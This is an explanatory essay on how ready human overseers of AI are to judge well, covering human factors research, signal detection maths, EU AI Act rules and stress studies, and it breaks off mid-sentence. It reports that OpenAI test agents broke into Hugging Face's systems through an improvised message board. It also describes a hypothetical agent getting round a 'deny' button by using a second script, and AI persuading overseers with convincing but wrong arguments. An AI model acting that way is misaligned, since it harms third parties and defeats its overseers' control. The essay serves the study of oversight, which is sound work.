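# Psychological and Ethical Readiness of Human Overseers of AI Systems

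## Who oversees AI systems and what readiness means

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, watches what an AI system does, judges it, and steps in when something looks wrong. Companies, hospitals and public authorities use human oversight as a safeguard for cases that technical protections miss, and the European Union has written it into law. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so having a person in the process is not enough.

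The safeguard therefore depends in part on the overseer's judgement, motives and state of mind when a decision comes up. Psychologists studied similar problems in radar watchkeepers, pilots and plant operators long before modern AI. Their field, human factors research, covers how people perform when using machines and why they make mistakes.

### Four overseers

A software developer who works with an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser) may be asked every few minutes to approve a single command. There is no deadline, but the agent waits for an answer and the developer wants the work finished. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the execution decisions, which include which commands to run. Most of what comes up for approval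 is thus the agent's own choice. The developer can refuse any of it, but often has to decide without all the relevant information. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, an account of a game about approving such commands, describes an agent that requests permission to read a user's command-line settings file. Approval exposes the access keys of users who store them in that file, but is less risky for users who keep them elsewhere.

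In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool checks a head CT scan for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist or emergency clinician can examine the same scan and form an independent opinion, but must do so quickly. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention. A senior radiologist may audit the decisions later, while a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs.

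An on-call engineer at an AI laboratory answers alerts about systems under test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described new rules in its technical report on the incident. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, before these rules, that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On-call staff work from logs, and there may be too many logs to review. According to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, four people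 told Reuters that OpenAI's tests sometimes produced more data than its monitoring could handle. OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies.

An executive usually has days to decide whether to stop a test or a release, and depends on what other people report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and advises the leadership, while a board committee provides independent oversight. Decisions at this level affect much more than one experiment. On 25 July, five days after it found evidence that its agents might be involved in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model in question and the models derived from it. The executive who makes such a decision must also answer for its commercial cost.

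Gaube and colleagues would class the doctor's work as real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm. They contrast it with systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system, and with compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. This describes the doctor's position fairly, but it fits the executive less well because cancelling a release prevents every later output at once.

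### Psychological and ethical readiness

Psychological readiness means being alert, rested, calm and skilled enough to judge well when a decision is due. Ethical readiness means that overseers know what the oversight is meant to protect and are willing to act on that knowledge even when doing so hurts them or their employer. A person can have either without the other. An exhausted engineer may care a great deal about safety and still misread an alert at four in the morning. A rested, expert executive may correctly read the evidence against releasing a model and release it anyway.

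Neither kind of readiness gives an overseer power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could have been ready in every sense and still made no difference. The EDPS also describes operators who have formal authority but do not use it because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. Fault is harder to assign in these cases, because some operators may lack commitment and others may work for employers who punish reasonable caution.

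In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight. Two of them, self-control and fitting intentions, overlap with psychological and ethical readiness.

There appears to be no validated measure of either kind of readiness for people who oversee AI. To validate one, researchers would have to show that overseers' scores predict their later hit rate (the share of dangerous cases they stop) and false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases they stop). Participants in the seminar suggested assessing overseers' motivation, efficiency, mental load, and knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task, which are sensible headings for a future instrument. Researchers could also draw on tests from older fields, such as the NASA Task Load Index (a workload questionnaire), the psychomotor vigilance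 task (a reaction-time test sensitive to lost sleep) and the Defining Issues Test (a measure of moral reasoning). But these tests were designed for other purposes, and good results on all three would not show that an engineer will pause an expensive test at night.

### Errors and violations

When an overseer fails, it helps to know what the person was trying to do. The British psychologist James Reason based his classification of unsafe acts on intention in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, the plan is right, but the person's attention fails and they do the wrong thing. In a lapse, the plan is right, but the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice. People who commit violations seldom want to cause harm, so Reason treated sabotage separately.

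A developer who means to click "deny" but clicks "approve" has made a slip. An engineer who sets an alert aside, intending to return to it, and then forgets has had a lapse. A doctor who studies a scan carefully but reads a bleed as a flaw in the image has made a mistake. Someone who approves a command unread, when company rules require reading it, has committed a violation. If the company has no such rule, it is harder to say whether this is a violation, because someone first has to define what safe practice would have been.

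The decision of 27 June is also hard to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's view that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The staff had investigated the alert and reached a conclusion, so if they erred, the error looks like a mistake rather than a slip. The later break-in does not prove that they erred, because that depends on what they could have known that day.

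The classification matters because the remedies differ. Even experts make slips, which a better screen layout can prevent, and a checklist can catch lapses. Mistakes call for better information or training. Violations have several causes, including weak commitment and workloads that make the official procedure impossible to follow. An employer who treats every violation as a moral failing will miss the ones caused by workload.

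### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

Reason's categories apply to any kind of work. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley proposed a set specific to automation. "Use" is their neutral term for an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on automation too much. "Disuse" means relying on it too little, often after many false alarms, as when an engineer mutes a noisy monitor. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who remain responsible.

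The Boeing 737 MAX seems to be an example of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Boeing gave the aircraft a system that adjusted the stabiliser automatically, and assumed that pilots would deal with unusual situations. According to the EDPS, poor transparency and inadequate training left pilots struggling to override the system in emergencies, and two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes the crashes partly to overreliance, but abuse seems the better label because the designers had given the pilots a task without equipping them for it.

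"Misuse" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In AI policy, it usually refers to malicious use, such as a criminal having a chatbot write fraudulent emails. In human factors research, it includes relying too much on a system without meaning any harm, as when a doctor accepts an AI tool's "no bleed" result without looking at the scan.

Automation bias is one cause of this innocent kind of misuse. It means accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Agreeing with a machine does not prove automation bias. The EDPS describes police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's scores for the risk of reoffending, as a classic case, but officers would also agree with correct scores. Cases where the advice is wrong provide stronger evidence. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS also cites, 27 radiologists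 read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped significantly where the suggestions were incorrect, even among experienced readers.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by having people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many routine ones. The programmer Simon Willison describes an Anthropic test in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. According to scalex.dev, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an automatic mode would replace constant permission requests as the default.

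### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Many of these problems have a common source, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. She argued that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, but designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator typically still has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

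Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An operator who has only been watching also knows less about the current state of the process. Because the system tends to fail in abnormal conditions, the operator needs more skill than usual but has less. Monitoring is also hard because people are bad at watching for rare events. If the computer is used because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

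The argument seems to apply to AI too. A developer who leaves four-fifths of execution decisions to an agent gets little practice in making the kind of decisions they are asked to approve. Anthropic's figures show who makes the decisions, but not whether users' skills have declined. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised, a working group described the issues as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". Gaube and colleagues accept that the issues are inherited but point to differences, including the opacity of current systems, agents that act on their own across many steps, and models whose performance changes over time. These differences probably make the overseer's position worse. A plant operator could spend years learning a process governed by stable physical laws, whereas the system an AI overseer learned last year may since have been replaced.

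### Time pressure, stress, fatigue and strain

Discussions of tired or hurried overseers often run together four conditions with different causes and remedies.

| Condition | What it is | How long it lasts | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Less time than a person would take to decide with care | Until the deadline | More time, or a safe default such as a pause |
| Acute stress | A bodily and mental response to a demand that feels threatening | Minutes to hours | The end of the threat |
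| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after lost sleep, long hours or night work | Hours to days | Sleep and breaks |
| Chronic strain | Wear from demands that continue without enough recovery | Weeks to years | Changes to the job itself |

Time pressure comes from the situation, while the other three are states of the person. An experienced emergency doctor may stay calm while making a decision in two minutes, whereas an executive with a week to decide may be under acute stress the whole time. The on-call engineer can easily face several at once. A page at night interrupts sleep, the 30-minute limit adds time pressure, and the possibility of a serious breach is frightening. If pages come every few nights for months, chronic strain may follow.

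This affects how widely any one study applies. An experiment that gives rested volunteers ten seconds per decision tests time pressure but provides little evidence about performance at the end of a night shift. Approval fatigue, despite its name, need not involve tiredness. A well-rested developer can acquire the habit in an afternoon, and sleep may not remove it.

### What EU law requires, and when

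The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight mainly for "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on listed uses and products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

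The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

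These provisions cover skill, which is one component of psychological readiness, and authority, which overseers need in addition to readiness. Neither article mentions rest, working hours or stress, unless "support" includes them, and neither deals with an overseer's willingness to act against their own interests. The duty on automation bias covers only awareness of it. The EDPS argues that operators' knowledge of a system's limitations is not enough, and that the system itself needs safeguards against operating beyond its intended function.

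Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed both in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because lawmakers set fixed dates instead of tying them to the completion of technical standards. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

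The AI literacy duty does apply now, but the same law weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said they made the change because compliance was a burden, particularly for smaller firms.

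The oversight rules will probably take effect in August 2028 for the doctor with the head scan. They may be weaker by then, because the amending law also lets the Commission limit Article 14 where product legislation already gives equivalent protection. A coding agent or an unreleased model under test is not a high-risk system merely because one of its commands could do damage. Articles 14 and 26 do not require OpenAI to keep its 30-minute rule.

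## Theories of what an overseer needs

The AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it does not define "effectively". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs four things to do this reliably: causal power (an available action that would avert the risk), epistemic access (knowing enough about the decision at hand to see that the action is needed), self-control (being able to carry out the action) and fitting intentions (aiming to reduce the risks).

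### The four conditions

Suppose an engineer reviews the commands of a coding agent that is preparing a software release. One command would delete the only backups of the company's customer records. The engineer reads it, sees the problem and clicks "deny", so the backups survive. If any one of the four conditions were missing, the outcome would be different.

An engineer lacks causal power if they click "deny" but the agent deletes the backups anyway, through a second script that needs no approval. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of button a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. If refusing would delay the release by a day, the engineer may not want to refuse, but still has causal power.

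An engineer lacks epistemic access if the "deny" button works but the approval window shows only the name of a maintenance script, not that it deletes the backups, and so approves the script in good faith. It would be enough for the engineer to know that the script deletes the backups, that customers would suffer, and that "deny" would prevent the deletion, since Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge.

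Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe sleep loss can remove this ability, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An engineer who has been awake for 22 hours, for example, may lack self-control and click "approve" before taking in a command, even though the window shows all of it. Sterz and colleagues think people can act quickly and still have self-control, as when someone hits a stop button by reflex just before a factory robot would injure a worker.

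Finally, the engineer may be rested, understand the command and have a working button, but approve the deletion because the release is due tonight. This engineer lacks fitting intentions. The condition does not require overseers to stop everything risky, because they should also give weight to the interests of users and other people. An engineer who denied every command for fear of blame would therefore seem to lack fitting intentions too.

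The conditions are easy to separate in an example, but a single factor can undermine several of them. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to knowledge, self-control and intentions. They expect time pressure to affect knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, since a person may not reach the button in time. A conflict between roles mainly affects intentions, as when a manager has to pick the best job candidates and also guard against unfair selection. Accountability may make people more careful if they have to explain their decisions, but they may stop overriding the system if they have to file a report each time. These links are based on reasoning and earlier psychology, and Sterz and colleagues say that many of them still need empirical research.

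### Moral responsibility plus fitting intentions

In Sterz and colleagues' account, effectiveness consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. On most philosophical accounts, people are responsible for an event only if they had a causal connection to it, knew enough about the situation, and acted with some autonomy. These conditions closely match Sterz and colleagues' requirements of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Anyone who meets all three requirements is responsible for reducing the risk, even if they don't want to, but they must want to reduce it to be effective.

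The formula gives the expected answer for most versions of the engineer. The engineer with the useless button and the one with the hidden script have an excuse, but the one who knowingly approved the deletion to meet a deadline does not. The exhausted engineer is a harder case. They lacked self-control when they clicked, so the formula implies that they were not responsible. Yet most people would blame them if they had stayed up playing games before the shift. Philosophers often handle such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, here the choice not to sleep. If the employer scheduled the 22 hours, the same reasoning makes the employer responsible. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer and an organisation can share responsibility for a risk, though they warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

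In their definition of effective oversight, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge and intentions from overseeing a university admissions tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. A company could therefore use the four conditions to look for gaps in its oversight, but not to certify that an engineer is fit to approve commands.

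### From one overseer to an organisation

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues builds on these conditions but organises them around two activities, monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. This divides epistemic access into parts that need different remedies. In the case of the hidden script, the information is unavailable, which a better approval window could fix. An engineer who sees the deletion but mistakes it for a routine clean-up may instead need training or a clearer rule about backups.

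For intervention, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether the action is feasible. Ability includes authority, skill and "willingness", by which they mean the person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. Willingness largely replaces fitting intentions, but it misses a distinction. One engineer may tolerate the deletion because they think the backups are unnecessary, while another knows that they matter and approves anyway. Both are willing to take the risk, but only the second has the wrong aim. The feasibility condition is a clear improvement. It covers the effort and money an intervention takes and any damage to reputation, so a designer has to consider how hard it is for the engineer to say no.

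In a larger change, Gaube and colleagues assess whole arrangements of people. The backups could survive the engineer's mistake if a colleague checked all deletions before they took effect. Two capable overseers could also fail together. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on a hiring process, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers. They also applied it to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These trials suggest that the template can expose gaps on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether filling it in reduces harm.

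The framework also separates three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding faulty outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The engineer's job is error detection, which requires telling dangerous commands from safe ones while the agent appears to be working normally. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems with many interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment.

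### Sensitivity and the criterion for stopping

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they raise an alarm.

Suppose that each command gives the engineer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands look more alarming on average, but some safe ones look frightening and some dangerous ones look dull. In the standard version of the theory, the impressions from safe and dangerous commands form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of apparent danger at which the engineer says "stop". Researchers calculate sensitivity from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

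d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Now suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. The engineer refuses 4 of the dangerous requests (80%) and about 50 of the 995 safe ones (5%). Sensitivity is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, which is good. But only about one refusal in 13 is correct, and the engineer's manager may well complain about the incorrect ones.

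Under pressure to approve more, the engineer cuts false alarms to 1%, or about 10 requests. The engineer's ability has not changed, so d′ is still 2.49. Since z(1%) is −2.326, z(hit rate) must be 2.487 − 2.326, or about 0.16, and the hit rate falls to about 56%. Fatigue then lowers d′ to 1.5 while the pressure keeps false alarms at 1%. z(hit rate) is then 1.5 − 2.326, or about −0.83, and the engineer stops only about 20% of dangerous requests on average.

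| State of the engineer | d′ | Safe requests stopped, out of 995 | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 5 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, no pressure | 2.49 | 50 (5%) | 4.0 (80%) |
| Rested, under pressure to approve | 2.49 | 10 (1%) | 2.8 (56%) |
| Tired, no pressure | 1.50 | 50 (5%) | 2.2 (44%) |
| Tired, under pressure to approve | 1.50 | 10 (1%) | 1.0 (20%) |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern follows from the model. The motive to approve raises the criterion from 1.64 to 2.33 standard deviations above the average safe request, while exhaustion moves the two curves closer together. The engineer who is rested but under pressure could return to 80% hits by going back to the old criterion, which would mean refusing about 40 more safe requests. The tired engineer could also reach 80%, but only by refusing about 254 of the 995 safe requests. Few employers would accept that for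 long, and letting the engineer sleep would be easier.

A criterion also implies a judgement about how bad it is to miss a danger. To keep total harm low, the engineer should stop a request when the expected harm of letting it through is higher than that of refusing it. With 199 safe requests for every dangerous one, as in this example, the 5% false-alarm rate is best for the rested engineer if missing a dangerous request is about 73 times as bad as refusing a safe one. The 1% rate is best if it is only about 13 times as bad. A manager who asks for fewer refusals is in effect asking the engineer to care less about the backups, perhaps without realising it. But leniency alone does not prove a bad motive, because even a conscientious engineer would have reason to stop fewer requests if dangerous ones became rarer.

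In practice, exhaustion and motivation can each affect both sensitivity and the criterion. A tired engineer may approve more requests to finish sooner, which shifts the criterion, and a motivated one may open the script and read it, which raises sensitivity. Researchers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to tell these effects apart, because a low hit rate could come from a change in either sensitivity or the criterion. They also need many dangerous cases. If a batch of 1,000 requests contains only five dangerous ones, an engineer with a true hit rate of 80% would catch three or fewer more than a quarter of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 56% would catch at least four about as often. A company could therefore rank the two wrongly after a single batch.

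### When human values and judgement fail

In all these calculations, someone already knows which requests are dangerous. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has questioned whether people can be relied on to know this. He did so in two posts from 13 and 16 December 2018, which appear on the *Human-AI Safety* page of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI.

Dai begins from two known weaknesses of machine learning. Systems often fail in situations unlike their training data, and attackers can craft inputs, called adversarial examples, that make them fail. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. People formed their moral intuitions in a narrow range of circumstances. In the discussion of one post, he imagines a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no reliable intuition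 about whether the player may shut the game down, or whether it helps to save the game first or to know that identical creatures exist in other copies. A wrong answer in either direction could have serious consequences.

According to Dai, an AI system could cause such failures without anyone intending it. It could give people new powers faster than their moral understanding develops, or options as hard to resist as an addiction. While trying to help, it could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. People could also use AI systems to manipulate others' values on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage because they can easily check whether a target has accepted a new belief, while a defender has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. Cutting off outside contact would block both and harm people's moral development.

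Persuasion is a problem for the four conditions. The engineer may have a working button and a full view of the command, be well rested and want to protect customers, and still approve the deletion because the agent gives a convincing reason. Sterz and colleagues could say that the engineer lacks epistemic access, since they include ethical and social knowledge where a task requires it. But the engineer would have no way of noticing the gap. In signal detection theory, persuasion that makes dangerous requests look safe lowers sensitivity, measured as d′. If dangerous requests came to look safer than ordinary ones, d′ would be negative, and the engineer would do worse than by guessing.

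One reader of the posts thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but replied that both may err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. Another reader trusted intuition more, saying it might stop someone whose grand theory of society required mass killing. Dai answered that intuition is also unreliable in conditions far from those that shaped it.

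A more basic objection was that a person's values cannot be wrong if they are the standard of right and wrong. This seems less of a problem for overseers than for people in general, because others set an overseer's task. If the engineer approves a deletion that customers would object to and the engineer would regret the next day, it is fair to call the judgement a failure without settling what makes values correct.

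Others accepted that people can fail in this way but disagreed about what to do first. One researcher gave priority to building AI systems that try to do what people want, and expected later systems to help with the rest. Another hoped to train overseers so that they would not have these weaknesses. Dai worried that this would give a small group power that might itself corrupt them. The exchange did not establish how common such failures are, but it gives a reason to test overseers on unfamiliar cases and against persuasive systems, since those who do well on routine commands may not do well under these conditions.

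### Changing the person or changing the system

In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue for training the people who oversee AI systems. This is one side of an older dispute about safety.

They describe oversight as a capacity that people can develop, made up of knowledge of AI, ethical discernment and awareness of human needs, including harmful ones. Like Dai, they think people bring their own desires and fears to AI systems, and conclude that an overseer must be able to examine and sometimes restrain those desires. They would teach this at every level of education, for example through scenario exercises in professional training. They expect education to last longer and cost less than constantly revising rules and audits. But their paper is purely theoretical, and they are still developing a way to measure the capacity.

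James Reason, whose classification of errors appeared earlier, argued in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000) for a "system approach", which treats errors as consequences of the conditions in which people work. He contrasted it with a "person approach", which blames errors on inattention, carelessness or moral weakness. He observed that the best people can make the worst mistakes, and that similar circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people. He concluded that organisations should expect errors and build several layers of defence. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

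In the engineer's case, several weaknesses had to coincide. The company gave the agent permission to delete files, kept its only backups within the agent's reach, used an approval window that hid the script, and put a tired person in charge. Moving a copy of the backups out of the agent's reach would protect them whatever the engineer's condition or intentions.

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker treats human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in an organisation, and so as the start of an investigation rather than its conclusion. He argues that people usually do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is, and that an investigator should reconstruct their view without hindsight. In the case of the OpenAI staff who let a test continue on 27 June, an investigator would ask what the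 alert looked like that day, how many other alerts the staff had seen, and what they expected to happen if they stopped the test.

The system approach has limits too. People design the system, and if the executive who sets the release date does not care about the backups, nobody may pay for a second copy. The approach could also become an excuse, since almost any bad decision has some cause in the surrounding organisation. Reason still kept a place for blame in an earlier book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), where he used a substitution test: would another person with similar training have acted the same way in the same situation? If so, punishing or replacing the individual is unlikely to help.

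The same test could help settle parts of the dispute. Researchers could give many engineers the same requests under the same conditions, then vary the conditions. If hit rates varied widely between engineers but little between conditions, selection and training would deserve more of the effort. If nearly everyone did well when rested and badly at the end of a long shift, employers should address the long shifts first.

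### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green (2021), of the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that either kind of improvement is enough to justify current policies on government algorithms. He examined 41 policy documents and found two flaws. First, the policies require people to perform tasks that, on the available evidence, they cannot do reliably. Second, the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms, because human review creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for harm. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

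In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, illustrates the first flaw with an imaginary medical tool called DocBot. DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the errors are independent, the doctor and DocBot will disagree in 26% of cases, and DocBot will be right in about 69% of those. A doctor who overrode DocBot at every disagreement would reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. Doctors could improve on DocBot only if they could tell when to override it, and an average accuracy of 80% does not show that they can.

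The article also supports Green's second point. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that human oversight reduces risk. Patients may therefore trust a diagnosis more because a doctor has signed it, even if the signature has not made it more accurate. Gaube and colleagues also warn that organisations can scapegoat individual overseers. The formula of Sterz and colleagues implies that an overseer is not morally responsible for a harm they lacked the power or knowledge to prevent.

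Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but think it is too early to dismiss the idea. They cite studies in which people did catch errors by automated systems, and designs that make better use of human judgement. In one design, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. People restricted in this way made more accurate decisions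 on certain tasks. This evidence counters the claim that people cannot help, but not the claim that many policies require oversight without checking whether people can help. In-Mind defends oversight differently, arguing that it may also let people obtain an explanation or contest a decision. A doctor who is less accurate than DocBot could still make this possible, provided the hospital gives the doctor enough information and authority.

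Green's demand for evidence seems right even if his critics are correct that some oversight works. It is also compatible with the four conditions, which an agency could use to decide what to test. His procedure is harder to apply to a private company that lets engineers approve an agent's commands, because no public body reviews that choice. But the company could still take the first step by testing its engineers on commands with known answers and measuring their hit and false-alarm rates before relying on their approvals.

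## Laboratory studies of judgement under stress and time pressure

A company that tests its engineers on commands with known answers also has to decide how much stress and time pressure to put them under. Psychologists have studied both in the laboratory, mostly by giving stressed and unstressed volunteers the same gamble or puzzle. Because researchers assign volunteers to the groups at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the stress. The differences are small on average and vary a lot between studies.

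### How researchers induce and measure stress

The standard method of inducing stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* describes a typical version. A volunteer gets five minutes to prepare, speaks for five minutes about why they suit their favourite job, and then counts backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17 for another five. Two people in laboratory coats watch without offering encouragement while a camera records.

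In the cold pressor test, volunteers hold a hand in water at 4 °C or below. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) reports that this causes a weaker response than the interview. Some laboratories combine the two. In *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022), students gave a speech about their own death, did the subtraction task and then put an arm in icy water. The control group read a magazine aloud, counted upwards in fives and put an arm in warm water.

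Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, reviewed 208 laboratory studies to find which tasks raise cortisol, a hormone the adrenal glands release under stress. Tasks raised it when people could not control the outcome or when others might judge their performance badly. An on-call engineer faces both conditions when a breach is not yet contained and managers will review the engineer's decision in the morning.

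To check that a stressor has worked, researchers ask volunteers how they feel and measure cortisol in their saliva. The two results often don't match. *Coping with Stress in Athletes*, a review, reports that only about a quarter of studies that used a mock interview to induce stress found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress. An employer could not use either measure as a substitute for the other.

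### Why the timing of a decision matters

Under stress, adrenaline and noradrenaline rise almost at once, while cortisol usually peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins. *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response* compared three stressors with a control condition. Cortisol was no higher than in the control condition immediately after the stressors or 10 minutes later, but at 20 minutes it was higher after the mock interview and after a cold-water test with an observer.

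A volunteer who decides immediately after a stressor is in a different bodily state from one who decides half an hour later. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2017) offered people lotteries immediately after a stressor, and 20 and 45 minutes after it had begun. Stressed people were less averse to risk at first and more averse by the last test. But in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, people took fewer risks immediately after stress. The safe option in that study was a guaranteed win, which takes less thought than weighing odds, so the volunteers may have chosen it to save effort.

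Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an engineer paged at 3:00 has until 3:30. If the page is the stressor, cortisol would peak between about 3:20 and 3:40, close to the deadline. The results of the lottery studies are too inconsistent to predict whether this would make the engineer more or less willing to let a test continue.

### Risk taking and reward

In *Anticipatory Stress Influences Decision Making Under Explicit Risk Conditions*, Starcke, Wolf and colleagues (2008) told 20 people that they would have to give a public speech, and compared them with 20 others on a dice game. Players bet on one number or on a group of up to four. A bet on one number wins or loses 1,000 euros of play money and has a one in six chance of winning, while a bet on four numbers wins or loses 100 euros and has a two in three chance. The people expecting to give a speech made worse bets, although the rules made all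 the odds clear.

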